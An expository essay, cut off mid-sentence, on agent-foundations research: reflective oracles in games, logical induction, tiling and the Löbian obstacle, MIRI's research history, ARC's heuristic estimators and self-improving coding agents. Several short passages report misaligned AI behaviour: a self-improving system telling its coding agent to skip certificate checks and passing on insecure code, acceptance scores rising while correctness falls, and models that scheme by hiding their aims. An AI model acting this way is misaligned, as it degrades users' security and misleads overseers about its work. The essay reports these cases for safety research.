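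In 2016, Leike and colleagues treated convergence in repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later judged that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved this step. Their 2025 paper supplies a strategy ζ, itself in the class, that can stand for an unknown opponent. For each other strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability which that strategy gives it. Suppose that each player assumes the others follow ζ, knows the game, sees all past moves and always chooses a best reply. Then for any ε above 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of some equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

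Bayesian players learn to randomise about equally between heads and tails in matching pennies, at least if they care little about later rounds. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer at random when two moves look equally good.

Earlier results had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar showed that, in games like matching pennies, several reasonable requirements conflict. One is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one makes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class doesn't meet this requirement, because it includes a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find which move the t-th program on a list is more likely to make, and makes the other one. Every deterministic strategy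 in the class is somewhere on the list, so each makes a move in some round that this strategy would never make.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. If the payoffs change by small random amounts, two moves almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that a countable class cannot include arbitrary real-valued disturbances. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties by how it divides the probability of programs that never finish. This answers the objection, but the theorem then relies on an oracle that fine-tunes the players' beliefs until their options tie, which is a strong assumption for a model of learning.

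### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to discover the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players play matching pennies against each other without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always chooses heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior makes it nearly certain that it will never earn anything again if it departs from its own pattern. Since that pattern keeps earning something, neither player tests this belief. An agent that relies on a logical inductor can refuse the $10 bill forever for much the same reason.

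The remedy is again a form of exploration. A player that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all the players do this over the oracle class, the probability that each is within ε of its best reply tends to 1, for any ε above 0. The result holds for any computable game with any number of players, including a single endless game with no repeated rounds. The players needn't know at the start that other players exist.

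Leike and colleagues proved the main result in 2016. The later paper gives fuller proofs and extends the oracle to more than two outputs. The announcement, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, describes most of the work as spelling out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper left implicit.

The equilibrium is also weaker than the one informed players reach. Players don't learn what would happen in parts of the game they never visit, so their plans for those parts may be poor. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* adds that Thompson sampling has to give up reward for long stretches before it converges.

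### Defecting against an exact copy

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that choose their best replies through a reflective oracle defect. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, or ⅓ more after the payoffs are divided by 3 to fit between 0 and 1. If action 1 is defection, E outputs 1 with probability ⅔ whatever the opponent does. Because ⅔ is greater than ½, every reflective oracle has to answer yes, and the agent defects.

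The agent defects even against an exact copy of itself. The oracle reports how likely the copy is to cooperate, and the agent holds that probability fixed while it compares its own moves, so nothing links its choice to the copy's. In Löbian cooperation, the search for proofs provides that link. NicerBot consults the same oracle and cooperates with its copy, so the oracle doesn't force agents to defect. But NicerBot follows a fixed rule instead of looking for a best reply.

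Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two players with grim strategies may cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever, depending on their priors, and both outcomes are equilibria.

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead changed the agent so that it has beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, so it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. The prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so the agent expects from the start that other agents will be somewhat like it.

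If their priors contain a grain of truth and meet a further condition, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Convergence alone doesn't ensure cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when the players are also unsure about the rewards, any set of deterministic strategies forms such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, because a player can be badly wrong about moves it never makes.

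### Whose oracle?

The existence proof shows that there is at least one reflective oracle, but there are many. *Cooperative oracles introduction* describes two players who each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, so how likely they are to cooperate depends on which oracle is used.

The post proposes using an oracle whose outcome can't be improved for one player without making it worse for another. Taken literally, this condition rules out no oracle, because for every program with a goal there is another with the opposite goal. For example, if a third program had the goal of making the two players defect, mutual defection would be acceptable. The proposal therefore ignores bystanders and counts only the programs on which a player's result depends. For the two matching players, this selects full cooperation. It can't help agents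 that choose best replies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is their only consistent outcome.

All these results also require the players to share one oracle. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will keep left and the other's predicts that both will keep right, each driver makes the best response to their own oracle's prediction and they collide.

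Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a "critical" assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* objects that the oracle in effect selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, whereas a realistic theory would have to explain how players reach one, perhaps by negotiating. The post also argues that reflective oracles probably wouldn't help with anything except other agents. It recommends models that specify only some facts about the environment, because an agent may notice a regularity in an opponent it could never simulate. The need to share an oracle seems the most serious problem, since two agents built separately would have no reason to agree on one.

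Meulemans and colleagues describe an alternative device that answers questions about one universal predictor, which itself consults the device. It leaves out the probability of programs that never finish instead of dividing it up arbitrarily. But all agents must then also share a prior, and each can consult the device only a limited number of times per action, so it cannot plan optimally over an unlimited future.

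### Computable only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues found an algorithm that approaches one. At stage k, it looks for answer probabilities for the first k questions in a list of all possible questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks them by running the programs those questions are about for k steps. If it can't extend its current answers without breaking the rules, it goes back and changes earlier ones. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so every answer eventually settles. But nobody can tell when an answer has settled, and one that has looked stable for a long time may still change. Wyeth and colleagues add that there are other reflective oracles that no program can approach.

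A logical inductor, by contrast, is a program that computes each day's prices in finite time. Two inductors also don't need to share a device, since each can assign prices to claims about the other's output. But the theorems about logical inductors hold only on sufficiently late days, and they constrain the outcome of a game much less, since prices can be accurate whether both players cooperate or both defect.

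Bounded rational inductive agents, which are also computable, are guaranteed only their maximin payoffs in the long run. In matching pennies the maximin payoff is 0, whereas two agents that share a reflective oracle each have an expected payoff of ½ from the first round onward.

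## Why researchers dropped, kept or returned to each formalism

Reflective oracles give stronger guarantees about games than logical inductors do, but MIRI's later work on trust used inductors. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team from 2017 to 2024, explained the choice in a research plan written after the team ended. An agent with a reflective oracle can foresee what other agents will do, which makes them easy to trust. Under the Vingean principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, and a theorem about agents with reflective oracles doesn't show how to do that.

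Researchers usually changed direction partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of money, staff and how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive. They wrote some of these reasons down only years later.

### Early doubts about the proofs

In 2013 critics mostly accepted MIRI's logic but questioned its relevance. In an online discussion with Fallenstein, Jacob Steinhardt argued that existing methods of program verification already showed how an AI could rewrite itself safely. The AI could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many classes and list every possible transition between them. It could then check a rewrite by checking a finite machine, which a computer can always do. Some safe rewrites would fail this check, but the AI could choose ones that were easy to check. More generally, Steinhardt suggested, it could accept a rewrite only if it came with a proof of safety.

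Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from exactly this rule, and that the Löbian obstacle arises when the AI has to justify trusting distant successors it can't study in detail.

Steinhardt still found the case for studying Löb's theorem too abstract, because human reasoning doesn't seem to run into the Löbian obstacle and MIRI had given no concrete example of a system that did. Fallenstein could offer only toy models and an informal picture of a future AI, since nobody could write down a real one. To find where they disagreed, Fallenstein imagined an exact computer emulation of Steinhardt that makes billions of changes to itself. If ordinary careful reasoning could keep the emulation's values intact, the obstacle would probably matter much less in practice. Steinhardt didn't think this was where they disagreed.

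People also disagreed about the purpose of the tiling paper. One critic compared safety research that ignores how AI will be built to parenting advice from a psychologist who has never met a child. The critic wanted MIRI to name a promising approach to general AI that the paper's model would roughly describe. The reply was that the paper was never meant to model such an approach, and the critic agreed that the same doubt applied to the previous 60 years of AI research.

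The critics now have the stronger case on relevance, because today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, which don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. Fallenstein's argument still holds for agents that do choose their actions this way.

### How logical uncertainty took over

MIRI's 2014 agenda already included logical uncertainty alongside the Löbian obstacle. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), an early version of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, called for caution because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A superintelligent AI would therefore have a reason to take resources that people are using. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the authors believed that doing theoretical research early would make it easier to design aligned systems later. These are reasons to start early and don't favour either proofs or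 probabilities.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, argued for a new theory of probability on the grounds that almost all formal theories of intelligence assume logical omniscience. In their test for a better theory, an algorithm assigns a probability that each number in a sequence of powers of 3 begins with the digit 1. Most of these numbers are far too large to compute. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many sequences of numbers, suggests that about 30.1% of them begin with 1, and the algorithm passes if its probabilities approach this figure.

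Researchers searching for such algorithms also published their failures. In June 2015, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) described an approach, inspired by Solomonoff's predictor, that fails the Benford test. Garrabrant published it because the failure was surprising and instructive.

According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the search ended with the first algorithm the researchers found that both passed the Benford test and became coherent in the limit. It had nearly all the properties in the final paper. They spent the next six months making the theory cleaner, and for much of that time they weren't sure whether to make it public.

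MIRI's researchers seem to have moved from proofs to probabilities mainly because logical induction worked well. They had already found ways around the Löbian obstacle by 2015, so the failure of the proof-based theory is a less convincing explanation.

Demski argued more directly against proofs in 2024. Demski thought probabilistic tiling results would probably be strong enough, and found their solutions less suspicious than the Löbian ones. Demski also thought that maximising expected value was a better model of an agent than proving every action safe, and preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole. These reasons explain why Demski didn't return to proofs, but they aren't evidence of why MIRI moved away from them a decade earlier. Probabilistic results also haven't yet been shown to be strong enough, since the 2025 tiling theorems need assumptions that the researchers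 who proved them consider too strong.

Demski did keep one part of the older approach, since reasoning like Löb's still seemed potentially important for cooperation.

### Reviewers and funders

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and published strong reservations about MIRI's research. It had asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers, and it compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

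A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The new probabilistic theory did better with this funder than the earlier papers had. But Open Philanthropy was judging the quality of the work, and a favourable review doesn't show that logical induction is the right theory for making AI safe.

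Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, criticised the whole programme in 2017. Dewey thought MIRI's theories probably wouldn't apply to the advanced AI systems that people would build, and noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Training AI systems to reason by learning from people seemed more promising to Dewey. MIRI's researchers replied that they wanted to understand good reasoning well enough to design reliable systems, and didn't expect anyone to build an AI directly from their theories.

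The reply answers the objection that logical induction is too slow to run. It does not refute Dewey's comparison with other research, because understanding ideal reasoning may still be less useful than understanding how trained networks behave.

### Research that MIRI didn't publish

In 2017 MIRI began a separate line of research that relied much more on hands-on programming, while continuing its work on agent foundations. According to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, it had wanted since 2015 to explore several research programmes once it could support a larger team, and it started after its view of the strategic situation changed. MIRI later called 2017 a big transitional year.

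In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that MIRI would keep new results private by default. MIRI worried that a better understanding of AI could help others build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without constantly judging whether each idea was safe to share.

The new research had the same broad aim as the old. MIRI called this aim deconfusion, meaning finding ways to think clearly about topics where people keep talking nonsense. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, including the prominent programmer Edward Kmett. MIRI expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019, short of its goal of ten.

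In December 2020 MIRI said that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Because MIRI hadn't published the research, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run into a mathematical obstacle, an engineering problem or a lack of time. The statement therefore isn't evidence against logical induction or provability logic.

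### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it ended the agent foundations team. MIRI's stated reason would apply to any theoretical programme that needed decades, and no new theorem had undermined the team's formalisms.

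Demski, who lost a job as a result, accepted much of the point about time. Progress on tiling had been slow and would probably remain slow. Abstract research often takes decades to become useful, and many people expected superintelligence within a few years. But Demski thought that the research was neglected relative to its importance, and knew of nobody else from the original effort who was still working on it. Tiling theorems could directly address the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI, and Demski hoped that more researchers, and perhaps AI itself, would speed up the work.

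Demski also believed that secrecy had slowed MIRI down, because private research gets less feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. The researchers had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but Demski was never clear on what would happen. Demski planned to work more openly after leaving MIRI.

Funding affected how fast this could happen. Demski asked for $144,000 to cover a year of research. One grantmaker provided $10,000 but turned down the main application, and most of the money eventually came from a private donor. Demski mentored four students without pay through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. With so few people involved, the slow progress since 2024 is only weak evidence that the mathematics is a dead end.

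Some readers questioned whether the Löbian obstacle was still worth working on. One suggested studying only AI systems whose basic learning algorithm never changes, which would avoid the need for a theory of unlimited self-modification. Demski replied that a learning system may develop agents inside itself that have their own views about self-improvement. Proving what the system eventually converges to wouldn't rule out such agents, because convergence takes too long in any interesting case.

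Demski spent years looking for decision procedures that would be trustworthy in the widest possible range of problems, but has set that search aside, at least for now, to study trust between two logical inductors. Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and plans to start with simplified formal arguments and then make their assumptions more realistic.

### Learning theory instead of logic

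In a 2018 research agenda, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the natural theory of intelligent agents is learning theory, which studies how well an algorithm can do in an environment it doesn't know in advance. The usual guarantee limits regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best available policy would have gotten. If the best policy averages a reward of 0.9 per round and the agent's average approaches 0.9, its regret per round approaches zero.

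The designer proves such a theorem about the agent, which doesn't have to prove anything itself. Kosoy could also treat mathematical uncertainty as uncertainty about an environment. An agent with access to a computer can learn facts about programs by running them, much as it learns other facts by experiment.

This removes the need for an agent to prove its own reasoning sound, but it makes irreversible mistakes a central problem. An agent that has to try everything will eventually fall into any trap, such as a harmful self-modification. Kosoy proposed letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids traps, which makes the guarantee depend on the adviser.

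Ordinary learning theory also works poorly in environments that contain other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy and the researcher Diffractor later developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a belief can be a whole set of possible environments. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. It can therefore use a partial fact, such as "every second bit is 0", without modeling the other bits. But the guarantee is cautious and may be far below what the agent could have earned with a more detailed model.

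### Estimates that new arguments can revise

Paul Christiano, who helped prove the 2013 reflection principle, later took up a third alternative to proofs at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021. Mathematicians can often estimate quantities that they can't prove much about. For example, if N is a billion, about one in a billion numbers near e^N is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. We can be confident that there are between 500 and 2,000, though proving it may take an impossible amount of computation.

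A heuristic estimator would turn such reasoning into an algorithm. It takes an expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value given those arguments. A proof checker similarly takes a statement and a proof, and the estimator's output should agree with the checker's when an argument is a proof.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. Calculating √101 gives a digit of 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

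A good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be part of Π. The proposed law is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that knows only the digit for √101 should guess 90.5 both for the sum and for its own later estimate, made after it sees the next digit. Logical inductors approximately obey a similar law about their later expectations.

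Christiano and colleagues also wanted a stronger property, error orthogonality. The error in an estimate shouldn't be correlated with any other estimate based on arguments the estimator has already considered, because the estimator could use that correlation to improve its estimate.

But an estimator could satisfy the first law with a trick, by detecting any request to predict its own later estimate and returning its current one. The paper compares this to a proof checker that treats statements about itself as a special case. For any particular proof, one can prove "if the checker accepts this proof, the statement is true" by running the checker. Löb's theorem restricts only the general version, which covers all possible proofs.

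The researchers therefore tried a more objective requirement, accuracy, which roughly means that errors average out to zero over a chosen collection of problems. They turned against it because of two examples.

- To estimate the average product of several related, normally distributed quantities, one would like to combine simple estimates into a better one. Finding the combination that makes a weighted sum accurate is in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle.
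- The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, each using one entry from every row and every column. A weighted sum of three natural estimates can be accurate on average and still give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries. This happens, for instance, for a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, whose true permanent is 0. Multiplying two of the estimates and dividing by the third avoids negative answers but isn't accurate in the required sense.

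The choice of problems to average over also seemed arbitrary. The 2024 paper rejects accuracy but reports no satisfactory replacement.

In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* explains with an example. Suppose a neural network causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ test inputs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million inputs in total.

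ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. The explanation would be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description, but it may be far too complicated for a person to understand. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network. A more useful version of the conjecture adds that finding the explanation takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to train the network.

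The first substantial results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from the distribution of inputs and calculates the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's activity layer by layer. For a network with n units per layer, it is provably about n times faster than sampling when the permitted error is small enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

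ARC gave up on proving what a network will do, but it still proves theorems about its estimators. Networks with random weights leave out the hardest part of the problem, since they have learned nothing that needs explaining. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that an explanation would have to cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, even though scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, and would have to leave out countless other details that don't affect performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that its answers had become much clearer by 2026.

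Christiano returned as ARC's executive director that year. *Returning to ARC* gives the agenda about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that trained networks can be explained in principle, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanations is practical. If the approach fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. Christiano still thinks the work is worth doing because existing safety methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and few researchers are preparing a replacement. Christiano treats the short time available, which counted against agent foundations at MIRI, as a reason to start on a backup now.

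### A Gödel machine without proofs

Engineers gave up proofs for a more practical reason than the Löbian obstacle. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before each rewrite, appeared before powerful language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the proofs because, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool may help one coding agent but confuse another.

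Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors. This agent studies its failures and changes its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Some of the best agents had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

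After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions that couldn't improve the agent making the changes, or that kept only the latest agent, did worse. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

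Higher benchmark scores show that an agent has become better at coding, but not that it has kept its other properties. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting agents with a benchmark that leaves out safety could worsen misalignment over successive generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour. The language model and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed, so the system modified only part of itself.

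This danger has appeared in later systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that can also rewrite its own method of improvement. Some of its test tasks used websites with untrustworthy security certificates, and the system told its coding agent to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The paper also cites evidence that the scores used to accept changes can rise while correctness on outside tests falls.

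Some successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine try to recover part of Schmidhuber's original idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine approximates his ideal by guiding its search with a measure of whole family lines of agents. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces proofs with statistical guarantees. Its rule accepts a change only if tests show that gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh possible losses on tasks it used to handle.

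Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and the rule allows its performance on the rest to shift by up to 10 percentage points on average. The agent could then lose 9 points overall, so gains on the failed tasks must add more than 9 points to the overall score. If measurement errors could account for another point, the rule can't accept any change once the agent's average score reaches 90%, because at most 10 points are left to gain. Checking each change's actual losses in more detail can raise this ceiling.

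Cai and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed gains add up over many changes if the error probabilities of all the steps sum to a small enough total. Under standard statistical bounds on an average score, meeting Fallenstein's limit of a one in 100 billion chance of error per change takes only about five and a half times as many test tasks as reaching 99% confidence in a single change. But a change that corrupts the agent's goals in one case in a million barely affects the average, so the guarantee doesn't cover the risk Fallenstein was worried about.

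### Researchers who kept proofs

Other researchers still want proofs for the most serious risks. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. The certificate can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, so the programme doesn't require certainty about what will happen.

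People justify trust in the verifier from outside the system, as they do with Amin's checker for self-modifying programs. The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't arise, and an untrusted AI can search for the certificate.

The hardest parts of the programme are the world model and the specification. A model of the whole world could leave out far more than the assumptions behind Rabin's encryption proof did. The programme's supporters hope to start with limited settings that people can describe well.

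Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that proofs, unlike explanations meant for people, can establish facts about a network that nobody understands. Researchers proved in 2018 that some networks with a single hidden layer resist certain misleading inputs, and in 2024 they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. But Christiano and colleagues think that strong guarantees about large networks are out of reach, because a short enough proof may not exist and might be impossible to find if it did. AI models can now write long formal proofs, as they did for most of Duclaux and colleagues' work on program cooperation. This makes proofs easier to find, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long.

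## How to judge whether a formalism should be given up

No theorem can settle the choice between proofs, logical inductors and reflective oracles, because each formalism comes with a different standard for which theorems are worth having. Philosophers of science have studied how physicists and chemists made similar choices. The philosophers' ideas need some adjustment for mathematics, because a theorem stays true even after everyone stops using it.

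### What a better theory can lose

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, pointed out that a new theory can fail to explain things that the old one explained. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the properties of substances with a few "principles". One of these, phlogiston, was supposedly present in all metals, which explained why metals have so much more in common than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's reform of chemistry discarded the principles and so lost the explanation. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists didn't consider it a fault in a theory that it couldn't explain such qualities. Quantum mechanics later let them return to the question, with great success.

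Any two theories leave different problems unsolved, so scientists choosing between them have to decide which problems are more important to solve. Kuhn thought that the ordinary methods of a science can't answer this question.

Researchers who change formalism can lose a guarantee about the agents they study, but they keep the theorem behind it. *Redefining Revolutions* (Aberdein, 2018) discusses a "law" that the historian Michael Crowe proposed in 1975, that revolutions never occur in mathematics. Crowe later softened this view and compared old theories to citadels that nobody ever attacked but that active mathematicians have left. Quinn writes in *A Revolution in Mathematics* that scientists threw out most of their older material as wrong, while most old mathematics was correct and needed only more precision. Fallenstein's endless chain of theories, for example, is as sound now as it was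 in 2013, unlike the phlogiston explanation, which was false.

### Judging progress

Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, judged whole research programmes over time. In a progressive programme, researchers predict facts that nobody expected, as Edmond Halley did when he used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet. In a degenerating programme, they only add assumptions to fit facts they already know.

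Agent foundations doesn't predict observable events such as the return of a comet, so its closest equivalent to a successful prediction is probably a good theorem that nobody was aiming for. Garrabrant and colleagues got many such theorems from the algorithm they found while working on the Benford test, so by this standard logical induction was clearly progressive in 2016.

Degeneration is harder to recognise in mathematics, because mathematicians often improve a theorem by adding a condition that excludes a counterexample. Lakatos knew this, and in his *Proofs and Refutations* lively debate shapes and improves mathematical concepts (Corfield 2022, *Thomas Kuhn, Modern Mathematics and the Dynamics of Reason*). He had hoped to bring his ideas about science back to mathematics (Corfield 2009, *Beyond the methodology of mathematical research programmes*), but he died in 1974. An added assumption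 seems a bad sign mainly when it comes close to assuming the conclusion, as Faith in Joint Argmax does in the 2025 tiling theorems.

Lakatos also advised patience. A young programme may need decades, and critics haven't refuted it until they have something better. He thought people could honestly stay even with a degenerating programme, as long as they kept the record public. MIRI's private research after 2018 didn't meet this condition.

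Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, proposed that a later theory is progress if it solves more of the important problems, even if it doesn't solve every problem the earlier one did. He admitted that nobody yet had clear criteria for telling one problem from another or for weighting them. This gap is serious for mathematics. For example, many properties of logical inductors follow from a single criterion, so they could count as many solved problems or as one. The proof-based theory has fewer successes to count, but one of them, approving an endless line of successors, still has no probabilistic equivalent.

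Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it applies better to formalisms. He argued that in the sixteenth century it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's theory but unreasonable, given the evidence at the time, to accept it as the best account of the cosmos. The theory's later success doesn't change this. Accepting a formalism means relying on its guarantees to predict what an agent will do, while pursuing it only means spending time on it.

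von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticises Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue whichever research tradition is progressing fastest. One difficulty with applying this suggestion to tiling is that the rate of progress depends on how many people are working, and very few have worked on tiling since 2024. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, instead weigh the expected gain in knowledge against the resources required. They also describe projects that are worthwhile whatever the result. For example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the search for the Higgs boson whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

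### A procedure

A reader can combine these ideas into six steps:

1. List the jobs that the old formalism was meant to do, with any deadline.
2. Restate each of its guarantees in the language of the new formalism.
3. Mark each guarantee as kept, weakened, lost or never worth having.
4. Look for the old formalism's obstacles in the new one. An obstacle that comes back probably belongs to the problem. One that disappears probably belonged to the formalism.
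5. Compare what the two formalisms assume and how much computation they need.
6. For each job, decide whether to adopt the new formalism, keep the old one, park it or abandon it.

The list of jobs matters because a decision can be sensible for one problem and not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of René Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the sun. This was a fairly reasonable way to explain planetary motion, and a much more reasonable one if Descartes also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church, because in his theory the Earth doesn't move relative to the fluid around it. Similarly, MIRI's decision to end its agent foundations team made sense if the job was to make AI safe within a few years, but it isn't evidence about which formalism best explains trust.

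Restating a guarantee is risky when one of its words has changed meaning. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds. Kuhn objected that the laws they derive are about Einstein's mass, which can be converted into energy, whereas Newton's mass is always conserved.

Some guarantees aren't worth restating. An agent that trusted everything its successors could prove would put off pressing the button forever, so a formalism that rules out such trust loses nothing useful.

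It is often wiser to park a formalism than to abandon it, that is, to stop working on it but write down what would justify going back. Corfield notes that mathematicians have more room than scientists and are less often direct rivals, and that ideas that seem defeated often return. For example, Paul Finsler's ideas reappeared in the theory of sets that can contain themselves. Abandoning a formalism makes sense when it turns out to be inconsistent, like the first version of the endless chain in which each system trusted the next one completely.

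### The 2013 logic as a test case

Logical induction replaced the 2013 probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues about three years after its release. The word "probability" changed its meaning, because the earlier logic assigned each sentence one fixed probability, while a logical inductor assigns a new one every day.

| Job | 2013 logic | Logical inductor | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
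| Respect every logical consequence | From the start | Only in the limit | Weakened |
| Know its own probabilities | To any precision | Within a shrinking margin, on late days | Weakened |
| Be completely certain about them | Yes, but also certain of a false sentence about itself | No | Never worth having |
| Give a guarantee for a particular moment | Yes | No | Lost |
| Leave open that its self-knowledge is reliable in general | No | Yes, if its theory is sound | Gained |
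| Trust its later beliefs | It has no later beliefs | In the limit | Gained |
| Run on a computer | Impossible | Possible but impractically slow | Gained |

The Kuhn loss is the guarantee for a particular moment. The logical induction criterion places no constraint on the prices of any particular day, so the reflection principle would be false if restated as "on every day, if a price lies between a and b, the inductor is certain that it does".

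Aberdein reports a test by Bruce Pourciau, under which a change is a revolution in Kuhn's sense if some truth of the old theory has no faithful translation that is true in the new one. The claim about the agent's beliefs has no such translation, but the theorem that a function satisfying the reflection principle exists is still true. So the change counts as a revolution if the test is applied to the claim, but not if it is applied to the theorem.

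The fifth row of the table needs some explanation. The 2013 system gave probability 0 to the true statement that it was coherent and satisfied its own reflection principle. A comparable statement for an inductor is "from some day on, my estimates of my own prices for this list of sentences are accurate to within a cent", which is true if an efficient program can write down the list. An inductor's limiting price is above 0 for every statement that its theory doesn't refute. A sound theory can't refute a true statement, so an inductor with a sound theory gives this one a limiting price above 0, though the price may be low.

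So this obstacle belonged to the 2013 formalism. Two others came back:

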